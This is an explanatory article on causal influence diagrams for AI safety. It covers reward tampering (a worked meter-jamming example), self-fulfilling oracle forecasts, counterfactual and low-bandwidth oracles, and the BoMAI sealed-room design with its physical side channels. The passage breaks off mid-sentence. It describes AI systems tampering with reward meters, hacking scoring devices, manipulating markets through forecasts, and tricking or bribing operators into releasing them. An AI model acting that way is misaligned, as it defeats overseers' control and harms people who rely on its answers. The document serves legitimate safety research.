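# Causal incentive analysis of boxed AI systems and reward tampering

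## How an incentive is read from a causal diagram

Causal incentive analysis is a method for working out which parts of the world an AI system could gain by influencing. An analyst draws a graph of cause and effect that includes the system's decision and the quantity it maximises, then checks the graph for certain paths. Researchers at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and elsewhere developed the core of the method between 2019 and 2021. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people choose well, and the researchers adapted these diagrams to predict how a machine trained on some objective will tend to behave.

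Two AI safety problems, boxing and reward tampering, call for this kind of analysis. Boxing means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through a restricted channel, such as typed answers to one operator. Reward tampering means that a system interferes with the rule that computes its reward or with the information that rule uses. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) class both as safety problems that are fundamentally about incentives. They also mention a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves makes a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. An agent playing for points could in principle use such a flaw to award itself the points without finishing the game.

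Barriers against escape or reward tampering work only if the designer has foreseen every route. An overlooked route matters much less if the system would gain nothing by taking it, which is why researchers also study the system's incentives. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, points out that one can reason about these incentives without fully understanding the system's internal workings.

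### The parts of a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph with no cycles and three kinds of node. A decision node stands for something the agent chooses. A utility node stands for a quantity the agent maximises, and if there are several, the agent maximises their sum. Every other node is a chance node. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence, so an outside change to the node at the tail might change the node at the head. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. A node with no information link to a decision may still strongly affect the outcome, but the agent has to choose without seeing it.

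*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard example. An algorithm picks posts to show to a user and earns reward for clicks. The choice of posts is the decision and the clicks are the utility. The diagram has an arrow from posts to clicks, because some posts are more inviting than others. It also has a path from posts through opinions to clicks, because posts affect the user's opinions and those opinions affect clicks.

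The graph shows only which variables depend on which. To calculate their values, the analyst adds a function to every node except the decision. The function for a node $V$ takes the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random input, $\mathcal{E}^V$, and returns the value of $V$. The random inputs are independent of one another and are the model's only source of randomness. Everitt and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model. The agent supplies the function for the decision node. This function is its policy, $\pi$, which takes whatever the agent observes, plus a random input that allows it to randomize, and returns a decision. Once the policy is chosen, the random inputs determine the value of every node, and one can compute these values by following the arrows. Averaging the total utility $\mathcal{U}$ over the random inputs gives the expected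 utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

Defining an incentive requires functions with separate random inputs, even though a table of probabilities for each node would yield the same expected utility. The definition compares two versions of the same case, here what a particular user came to think and what she would have come to think had the algorithm shown her different posts. This comparison requires changing the posts while holding her random inputs fixed, and a table of probabilities does not specify those inputs.

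For a similar reason, the arrows have to be causal, and statistics alone cannot determine where they go. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that imply the same probabilities under every policy, but only one has an arrow from a variable $X$ to the utility. If $X$ does affect the utility, only the diagram with the arrow correctly shows whether the agent has a reason to influence $X$.

### Value of control

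Would the agent do better if someone handed it control of $X$? To make this precise, let the agent choose a new function $g^X$ for that node along with its policy. The new function may use only what the old one used, namely the parents of $X$ and its random input. Write $V^*$ for the highest expected utility that any policy attains in the model as it stands, and $V^*(g^X)$ for the highest that any policy attains once $g^X$ has replaced the old function. Then $X$ has positive value of control if some replacement raises the figure:

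$$\max_{g^X} V^*(g^X) > V^*$$Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives about the smallest possible case. A player earns one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed, without seeing it. The best expected score is 0.5. A player who controls the coin can lay it heads up every time and guess heads, for a score of 1, so the value of control is 0.5.

A causal diagram allows control over $X$ to have positive value exactly when a directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node after the analyst deletes every information link that an optimal policy can ignore. The deletion matters because the path may run through the decision itself. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues illustrates this with a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to keep its user fit. The program sees the step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker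 calculates from the step count alone. Control over the user's physical activity would be valuable because activity improves fitness. Control over the step count would be valuable indirectly, because the program could make the count more accurate, say by updating the tracker's firmware, and so give better advice. Control over the distance estimate would have no value, because the estimate adds no information to the step count, an optimal recommender ignores it, and no other path leads from it to fitness.

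### The control incentive

In that diagram, a calorie recommendation has no effect on the user's activity or on the tracker. Control over them would be valuable to the program, but it has no means of getting it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected to treating value of control as an incentive for this reason. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if no move could bring this about. They proposed a narrower notion, which also requires that the agent's decision be able to influence the variable in question.

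Its definition rests on a nested counterfactual, that is, a hypothetical inside a hypothetical. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have taken had the decision been $d$, with all random inputs unchanged. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision stood. One computes it in two passes:

1. Fix the random inputs, set the decision to $d$, follow the arrows as far as $X$, and write down its value.
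2. Go back to the agent's actual policy with the same random inputs, force $X$ to the value written down, and compute the utility.

In the example of the posts, suppose the algorithm shows an apolitical post, and let $d$ be the alternative decision to show a political one. The nested counterfactual is then the number of clicks the apolitical post would get if the user had the opinions that the political post would have produced. The alternative decision therefore affects clicks only through the user's opinions.

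An agent has a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $\mathbf{pa}^D$ that it might observe, and some alternative decision $d$, for which the actual utility and the nested counterfactual differ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \,\big|\, \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0$$

In words, there is a control incentive on $X$ if the agent's utility depends on which decision $X$ responds to, with all effects that don't pass through $X$ still following from the agent's actual decision. The condition uses "not equal" rather than "greater than" because it covers both losses and gains. An optimal agent might lose utility if $X$ stopped responding as it does, or gain utility if $X$ responded as it would to some other decision. The definition excludes effects that make no difference to the agent's utility. If every optimal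 policy changes $X$ but nothing the agent values depends on $X$, there is no control incentive on it.

The names of these notions changed from paper to paper. In 2019, positive value of control was called an "intervention incentive". Everitt and colleagues considered calling it a "control incentive" but decided against it because they thought an incentive to control something should apply only to what the agent can influence. The 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues then used "control incentive" for the narrower notion with the nested counterfactual. The 2021 paper changed that to "instrumental control incentive", since control of $X$ is a means to utility, and returned to the old decision-analytic term "value of control" for the broader notion. The 2021 formula for an instrumental control incentive does not specify how many alternative decisions $d$ have to make a difference. The 2020 version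 requires only one, and that must be the intended meaning, because setting $d$ to the decision the agent makes anyway changes nothing.

### The criterion and its proof

A diagram admits a control incentive on $X$ if the incentive exists in at least one model with that graph (one choice of functions and probabilities). Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

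The "only if" half, which logicians call soundness, has a short proof. If there is no such path, then one of its two stretches must be missing.

- If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, then changing the decision never changes $X$. For every setting of the random inputs, $X_d$ is the same as $X$. Forcing $X$ to a value it already has does nothing, so $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$.
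- If no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node, then forcing $X$ to any value whatever leaves every utility node as it was. Again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$.

Either way, the expected difference in the definition is zero, so there is no control incentive. This argument does not depend on the particular functions or probabilities. It also does not assume that the policy is optimal, so the conclusion holds for suboptimal policies too.

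The two cases of the proof correspond to two kinds of remedy. Walls, locks and secure hardware are meant to cut the path from the decision to $X$. Changing what the system is rewarded for can cut the path from $X$ to utility. Everitt and colleagues apply the second remedy to the example of the posts, where clicks depend on opinions and the designers do not want the algorithm to manipulate users. They propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward, so there is no control incentive on opinions. The control incentive on predicted clicks remains, so the algorithm still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

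The proof of the "if" half, completeness, builds a model from any path that runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Every node on the path copies the one before it, the decision can be 0 or 1, and everything off the path is set to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If $X$ had responded as it would to a decision of 0, the utility would have been 0, so there is a control incentive on $X$.

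### Why a path shows only that an incentive is possible

A causal diagram can show that a particular system lacks a control incentive, but not that it has one. If the path is missing, no model with that graph has the incentive, so a designer who trusts the graph can stop there. If the path is present, some model with that graph has the incentive, but the designer's model may not. The copying model in the completeness proof, for example, is artificial. Completeness guarantees that no test based on the graph alone can be sharper, because any test that ruled out more would sometimes be wrong. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or which of two is stronger.

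Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that their graphs can overestimate incentives, so a path can be a false alarm. They point to a related 1995 theorem by the statistician Christopher Meek, which shows that if a causal graph permits two variables to depend on each other, they do so for almost all choices of probabilities. Everitt and colleagues think a similar result probably holds for incentives. If it does, false alarms occur only when the numbers in the model have particular exact values. This would partly reassure an analyst who treats every path as a warning, but engineered devices are often exact, with components that either always work or never do.

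Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its proxy. An agent with no control incentive on $X$ may have one on $Y$, and pursuing $Y$ may lead it to the same decisions as an incentive on $X$ would. This can happen in the redesigned recommender if the model that predicts clicks learned from people whose views had already shifted under a stream of earlier posts. Its predictions then include the effect of manipulation, and rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks brings back much of what the redesign was meant to remove. To avoid this, Carey and colleagues suggest training the click model on users who each saw a single post.

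### A worked example: the meter

Suppose an agent has to choose between working and tampering. Working completes a task with probability 0.8. Tampering leaves the task undone, but with probability $q$ it jams a meter so that the meter always reads 1. If the meter is not jammed, it reads 1 when the task is complete and 0 when it is not. The agent's utility is the meter's reading.

The diagram has four nodes: the decision, the task (complete or not), the state of the meter (honest or jammed), and the reading, which is the utility node. Arrows run from the decision to the task and to the meter's state, and from each of these to the reading. Both the task and the meter's state lie on a directed path from decision to utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on each. Whether each incentive is present depends on $q$.

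| | $q = 1$ | $q = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of working | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of tampering | 1 | 0.7 |
| Optimal decision | tamper | work |
| Utility if only the meter's state responded to the other decision | 0 | 0.94 |
| Utility if only the task responded to the other decision | 1 | 0 |
| Control incentive on the meter's state | yes | yes |
| Control incentive on the task | no | yes |

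When $q = 1$, tampering always succeeds and yields a utility of 1, so the agent tampers. If the meter's state alone had responded as it would to working, the meter would have been accurate and, with the task still undone, would have read 0 instead of 1. There is therefore a control incentive on the meter. If the task alone had responded as it would to working, it would have been complete four times out of five, but the jammed meter would still have read 1. The utility is unchanged, so there is no control incentive on the task. This is a false alarm of the kind described above, because the diagram contains a path through the task but there is no incentive on it. The incentive is absent only because $q$ is exactly 1. With $q = 0.9$, tampering is still optimal, but the meter stays accurate one time in ten, and a completed task would then help. Expected utility would be 0.98 rather than 0.9,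 so the incentive on the task returns.

Now let $q = 0.7$. Working yields 0.8 and tampering yields 0.7, so the agent works rather than tampers. Suppose the meter responded as if the agent had tampered, while the task still responded to the agent's work. With probability 0.7 the meter would jam and read 1. With probability 0.3 it would stay accurate and read 1 only if the work succeeded, which has probability 0.8. The expected reading would be $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$, higher than the 0.8 the agent expects from working. The agent therefore still has a control incentive on the meter, even though its optimal choice is not to tamper.

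An incentive in this sense therefore shows where trouble would come from if the agent's options changed, but it does not predict the agent's behaviour. The agent would like both a jammed meter and a finished task, but each of its two options offers only one of these, and the task is worth more. If the agent had a third option, to work and tamper at once, that option would be worth 0.94 and would be optimal. A designer who had watched the agent work honestly at $q = 0.7$ would have had no warning of this. The incentive on the meter disappears only at $q = 0$, when tampering cannot jam the meter, and the arrow from the decision to the meter's state then does not belong in the diagram.

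*Agent Incentives* and the other papers treat incentives as a guide to behaviour, though Carey and colleagues call the prediction imperfect. The formal notion of intention more closely matches what an agent is trying to do. Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), tie intention to the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling the variable through the decision. The agent that works at $q = 0.7$ does so for the sake of the task, and the state of the meter is not part of its reason. Ward and colleagues nevertheless proved that intention and control incentives have the same graphical criterion, so a diagram alone cannot distinguish them.

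Value of control and the control incentive differ here too. At $q = 0.7$, an agent that could set the meter's state directly would always jam it, raising its best expected utility from 0.8 to 1. At $q = 1$, setting the state directly would add nothing, because the agent already gets 1 by tampering. The meter's state then has no positive value of control, but there is still a control incentive on it.

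The meter's state has its own node, with no arrow into it from the task. The analyst has to draw this node separately from what the meter measures to learn what the agent stands to gain from the meter itself. If the question had been about the reading instead, the counterfactual with tampering at $q = 0.7$ would have come to 0.7, because everything upstream of a variable, including the task here, responds to the alternative decision along with it. There would still be a control incentive, but comparing 0.7 with 0.8 would only restate that tampering is the worse option.

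### One decision and many

The theorems above cover diagrams with a single decision, but most systems of interest act repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues mention two ways to reduce a sequence of actions to a single decision. The analyst can treat the choice of an entire policy as one decision. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves step by step through a series of states, one node then represents the rule that governs every action. Alternatively, the analyst can assume fixed policies for the later decisions, which turns them into ordinary chance nodes, and study the remaining decision. This shows what purpose the present action could serve, but the answer may change under different assumptions about the later policies.

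Later work has made the most progress on value of information, which is like value of control but concerns what an agent would benefit from knowing. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), Chris van Merwijk and colleagues proved the first complete graphical criterion for it in diagrams with several decisions, provided the diagrams are soluble. Roughly, a diagram is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order that lets one find the best policy for each without knowing the policies for those later in the order. This is always possible when the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, but may not be when the agent forgets or when members of a team cannot share what they know. For diagrams that are not soluble, Carey showed that an observation can be useful in many of the graphs where the strongest existing test does not rule it out,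 but there was still no complete criterion in 2024.

The definition of a control incentive is less settled when there are several decisions. Carey's thesis discusses several possible ways to generalise it and how they relate to one another. *Counterfactual Planning* takes a more constructive approach, which its author describes in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives*. The paper takes the device that protected the user's opinions, a reward that depends on a model of the past, and extends it to agents that take many actions.

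## Question-answering systems and answers that make themselves true

The simplest boxed system only answers questions, and AI safety researchers call it an oracle. Its diagram has four nodes. The query is a chance node with an information link to the answer, which is the decision node. The world state, such as the price of a share a week from now, is a chance node that determines the correct answer. The reward is the utility node, and it has arrows from the query, the answer and the world state because it depends on whether the answer to the query is correct.

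The system could gain by steering the world only if the diagram also has an arrow from the answer to the world state. Ordinary supervised learning lacks that arrow. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the system's answers cannot affect the source of the correct labels. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat whatever a classifier outputs. But a forecast can affect a share price, because traders who read the forecast will act on it. This completes the path from answer through world state to reward, so by the path criterion the diagram admits a control incentive on the world state.

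Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system receives its reward for a correct answer. The system stays in its box throughout, since it does nothing but answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, raise another concern about answers, which is that a capable enough system might use them to trick or bribe people into releasing it. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible output would lead to escape.

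Forecasts can also fulfil themselves without any such incentive. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI system predicted their choices by a fixed rule. Over the session, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their behaviour. A system with the incentive would also select, from the possible answers, those whose effects raise its reward.

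### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the report can affect the outcome.

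One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the forecast, and the probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each exactly right once published. All three are honest, but the bank's customers would care which one was published. Under the quadratic rule, the system's score is twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it gave to each outcome. The forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82, and the forecast of 60% has 0.52. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, even though it overstates the probability of a run. Publishing it makes that probability 0.946, for an expected score of $2 \times 0.946 - 1 = 0.892$.

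Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never an honest one. If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, some scoring rule brings the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes. Such rules make the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another, and they still favour either the highest or the lowest of the self-fulfilling forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

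### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke leave the answer's accuracy as the goal and change when it counts. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows, in the version that Everitt and colleagues describe:

1. A user submits a query, and the system produces an answer.
2. A biased coin selects one of two modes. The system has no information about how it lands.
3. In read mode, the system receives a reward of 0, whatever it answered. People then read the answer.
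4. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. A machine stores it, waits until the true outcome is available, and pays 1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was not.

Neither mode gives the system a control incentive on the world state, because each cuts the path from answer to reward at a different place. Read mode removes the arrows into the reward, because the reward is always 0. Reward mode removes the arrow from the answer to the world state, because investors can't react to an answer they don't read. In reward mode the system would still benefit from controlling the world state, but it can't do so through its answer.

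The system must not be able to predict the coin flip. If it could tell that it was in read mode, every answer would be worth 0 to it, and it would have no reason to prefer a helpful answer to a harmful one. The answers people read are useful only because the system has to choose them as if they might be scored.

The system has no incentive to control the world state, but an analyst who draws both modes in one diagram, with the coin as a chance node, could wrongly infer one. The answer affects the world state in read mode, and the world state affects the reward in reward mode, so the diagram contains a path from the answer through the world state to the reward. Under the definition of a control incentive, this path is not enough, because the utility would be the same if the world state had responded to a different answer. In read mode the reward would still be 0, and in reward mode the world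 state would not change.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues avoid the false alarm with a twin network, a diagram that shows two worlds side by side. An arrow runs from the answer to the actual world state, but none runs from that state to the reward. The reward depends instead on the state of a counterfactual world in which nobody reads the answer, so the answer cannot affect that state. The only path from answer to reward is then the direct one, and the system can gain only by matching its answer to the counterfactual world. The twin network gives the same ranking of answers as the coin. If the coin selects reward mode with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected reward is $\varepsilon$ times the expected score in the counterfactual world, and multiplying every answer's value by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

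Suppose the system can choose between two answers. "The firm will fail" is right 95% of the time if people read it and 2% of the time if they don't. An honest forecast of the firm's share price is right 60% of the time either way.

| | "The firm will fail" | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Right if people read it | 95% | 60% |
| Right if nobody reads it | 2% | 60% |
| Expected reward of an ordinary system, always read and always scored | 0.9 | 0.2 |
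| Expected reward of a counterfactual oracle, hidden and scored one time in ten | −0.096 | 0.02 |

For the ordinary system, announcing the failure has an expected value of $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ and the price forecast $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so it announces the failure. For the oracle, the announcement has an expected value of $0.1 \times (0.02 - 0.98) = -0.096$ and the price forecast $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, so it gives the forecast. Hiding answers less often would bring both of the oracle's figures closer to zero without changing which is larger. It would also slow learning, since the oracle learns only from hidden answers.

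For numerical questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the payments of 1 and −1 with a proper scoring rule. Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the answer, and $g$ any smooth, strictly convex function. The score is

$$S(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$$

This is the height at $F$ of the line that touches the curve $g$ at $o$. Its average is the line's height at the expected value of $F$. The line lies below the curve except where it touches, so the average is highest when $o$ is that expected value. Only hidden answers count, so the best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The scoring rule again guarantees honesty, because a hidden answer has no effect on $F$.

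### The unread world and the real one

Users therefore get a correct answer about a world slightly different from their own. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the difference in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction became public, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if the prediction had stayed hidden earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The prediction that comes true when published is 10.5, and an ordinary system scored on public predictions would learn to give it.

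How much this gap matters depends on the question. It helps with warnings, because a user who asks about future risks wants to know what will go wrong if nobody acts, so that they can prevent it. But a forecast that thousands of people will trade on may be of little use. An answer can also do harm even if the system has no incentive to influence the world. For example, a price forecast chosen for its accuracy in a world where it goes unread can still move the market when people read it.

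Asking an oracle to predict a world in which its answer stays hidden may also expose users to messages from a hostile AI system. A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a call for good questions to put to an oracle, proposed that users promise to write a message to their past selves a week later if the answer stays hidden. The oracle's task is to predict that message. The same commenter warned that if users chained such messages together to reach further ahead, and a hostile AI system arose in the predicted world, that system could write the message and the oracle would deliver it to the present.

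Users who need an answer and find it hidden will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the hidden answer would then be scored in a world where people had read another answer to the same question. Suppose that after a hidden answer, users put the question to an identical system and read its reply with probability $r$, and that both systems say the firm will fail. The hidden answer's expected reward is then $0.9r - 0.96(1-r)$. When $r$ exceeds about 0.62, this is more than the 0.2 from the price forecast, so the system again has an incentive to predict failure.

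The rule against asking twice is hard to enforce when several organisations have oracles. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each system predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden and the other's is public. Each forecast therefore has to account for the other, and the pair can settle only on a forecast that comes true once published. A shared coin flip that hid every oracle's answer at once would prevent this, if everyone used it. Rubi and Johannes think the full remedy is to have the system predict a world in which oracles cannot exist, but they don't know of a way to train a system to do that.

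### Questions that a machine can check

In reward mode, a machine has to establish the right answer without anyone reading the oracle's reply. This limits what users can ask. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be ready to test it whenever the answer is hidden. Otherwise the machine has nothing to compare the answer with, and the answers that people do read will be no better than the scoring.

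Some questions that look uncheckable can be recast so that they can be checked. *Contest* gives the example of a funder with a million possible safety projects. The funder commits to picking two teams at random whenever the answer is hidden, paying both for a year and comparing their results. The question becomes which team would most consistently do better than the others. The funder doesn't have to define a good project in advance, but does have to pay for randomly chosen ones.

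The diagram includes the scoring machine, which takes in the answer and outputs the reward. In reward mode, a path therefore runs from the answer through the machine's state to the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that state. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system can't manipulate the machine. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) at first thought this would be easy to arrange by storing the answer in isolation, producing the correct label without it, and computing a simple distance between the two. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the score still comes from a physical device, and that making that device hard to hack runs into the same problems as boxing.

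Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not optimise for such hacking, and that the real issue was which goal the trained system ends up with. Wei Dai then distinguished a system that minimises the true distance between answer and label from one that minimises the number the device computes. The two behave identically in every training episode where no hacking occurs, so they receive the same scores. Even a system with the true distance as its goal might try to change the label. He concluded that the design needs a system that chooses its answer as if it had no influence on the label, and he doubted that training would naturally produce one. This objection seems to me the hardest to answer with a better machine, because the problem is in the trained system.

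### Caring only about the current question

The calculation for the failing firm counts only the reward for one question. Without that assumption, the reward of 0 in read mode no longer rules out a self-fulfilling answer. The price forecast beats the announcement of failure by 0.116, so the system would do better to announce failure if the firm's collapse raised its expected reward on later questions by more than that. Rubi and Johannes describe how this could happen. A system that maximises its total accuracy over all the questions it will face gains from easy ones, and it could skew its present answers to bring them about.

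Most common training methods optimise each episode separately, as Christiano noted in the discussion of Wei Dai's post. Rubi and Johannes accept that a system trained this way will more likely than not care only about the current question. But they add that no existing method can guarantee this, and that nothing in the training pushes towards it, since a system that also cared about later questions would score just as well on past data. They also think that caring only about the current question is not always enough. A system might treat its own answer as evidence of what its copies will answer, and so choose answers that would benefit all of them if they all chose alike.

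### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer. Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list that its designers have checked, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". For longer replies, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. To ask which share will do best next week, they would list the companies and reward the system according to the rank of its choice, from 1 for the best performer down to 0 for the worst.

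The diagram is the same as for the ordinary question-answering system, with both arrows. The control incentive on the world state therefore remains, and safety comes from the system having no dangerous option, so the choice of question matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether the oracle announces it or leaves the reply blank. The question about the failing firm does not meet this condition, because the price forecast would score best after a blank reply, but the announcement of failure scores best when the oracle announces its answer.

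Using people's judgement as the reward makes it possible to ask an oracle subtler questions. For example, a funder could back the research project the oracle names and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seems to have done. The funder's opinion then lies on the causal path to the reward, so the oracle can get as much reward for naming a project that merely impresses the funder as for naming a good one.

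Designers can build a long answer from several short ones. Suppose a five-bit answer is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. The designers might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can check only the full answer, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message that increases both oracles' rewards when someone reads it. A single oracle that maximizes its reward over several questions poses the same problem.

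### Removing the gain without hiding answers

Hiding real answers deprives users of information, and several later proposals try to avoid this. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the system plans using a model in which nobody reads its answers. People can still read every real answer, but the system depends on its model to predict what would happen if they didn't.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition between forecasters to remove the incentive to steer a decision. A decision-maker asks what would follow from each possible action and then takes the most attractive one. A single forecaster can gain by making a good but uncertain action look bad. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The second is easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is about −0.56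 if the decision-maker takes it and −0.69 if the decision-maker takes the first. The forecaster can therefore expect a better score by understating the first action's chances. Hudson has two or more forecasters answer and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. An outcome that is easier to predict then helps all of them equally, so the gain from steering cancels. He proved that if all the forecasters know the same things, then in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, training on this score prevented steering and also reduced it in models that had already learned it. The causal diagram still contains the path from forecast through action to reward, so one could not tell from the graph alone that the incentive was gone.

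One can also train a forecaster without rewarding it for how its forecasts change the world. Oesterheld and colleagues consider methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then observe the new probabilities and repeat. In the bank example, suppose each new forecast equals the probability of a run that resulted from the previous forecast. Any starting forecast below 60% then leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. The final forecast is honest and was not selected for its score, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Hudson warns that the model could still end up steering outcomes, for instance if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers or markets favour whichever models prove most accurate in use.

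*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) closes one of these routes by forbidding developers to select among versions of a model based on the model's errors after deployment. When several forecasts would make themselves true, a separate component picks one using explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) instead has the system report a set of values, which shrinks to a single estimate when the report does not affect the outcome. The report may still influence the world, but the system can no longer choose among self-fulfilling answers.

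## A sealed room and rewards that end with the episode

A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Another design lets a person read every answer but prevents them from acting on it in the outside world until the reward is final. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes such a system, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

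BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it learns to choose actions that bring it reward. Cohen and his co-authors worry that a very capable reinforcement learner could earn the most by taking over whatever supplies its reward and neutralising anyone who might interfere. This is a case of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with almost any goal are likely to seek power because power helps with most goals. BoMAI is meant to be an exception.

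### The room and the door

The computer sits in a room with a human operator and one door. BoMAI works in episodes of $m$ steps. At each step, it prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply, also of limited length, and a reward between 0 and 1.

No information can leave the room while the door is shut. An operator who wants to leave presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI then gets a reward of 0 and an empty reply for each remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. Each episode also has a time limit.

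The operator judges work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. Cohen and colleagues don't count his presence as a safety measure, and for simple tasks they would let an automatic scorer replace him. He makes the room harder to build, because a computer with no network connection can still affect the outside world through the person who reads its screen, so the room has to confine him as well.

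In an appendix to the 2019 preprint of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter sketch such a room. The operator works in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds it, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. The computer is inside the inner concrete wall. The operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and his colleagues put the danger to the operator well below that of coal mining or space flight.

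The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. Cohen and colleagues would damp the vibration and mask the rest with random noise. They also consider whether someone outside could locate the operator by the neutrinos his body blocks, but a typical person blocks only about one every few years. They think a nation or a large company could afford the building.

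The last part of the design is BoMAI's objective. At step $j$ of episode $i$, it chooses actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\right]$$

where $r_{(i,j')}$ is the reward at step $j'$ of episode $i$. The sum stops at the last step of the current episode, which makes BoMAI a myopic agent. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that the mentor takes over falls to zero. The proof assumes that the true account of BoMAI's environment is among the hypotheses it considers. BoMAI would therefore have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, which is far beyond any practical computer.

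### The diagram

The causal diagram of an episode has nodes for BoMAI's actions, the state of the room (including the operator), the operator's replies and the rewards. The state of the outside world has its own node. Room and outside world can influence each other only between episodes, when the operator leaves and comes back. An action in episode $i$ can therefore reach the outside world, and from there a reward, only by this route:

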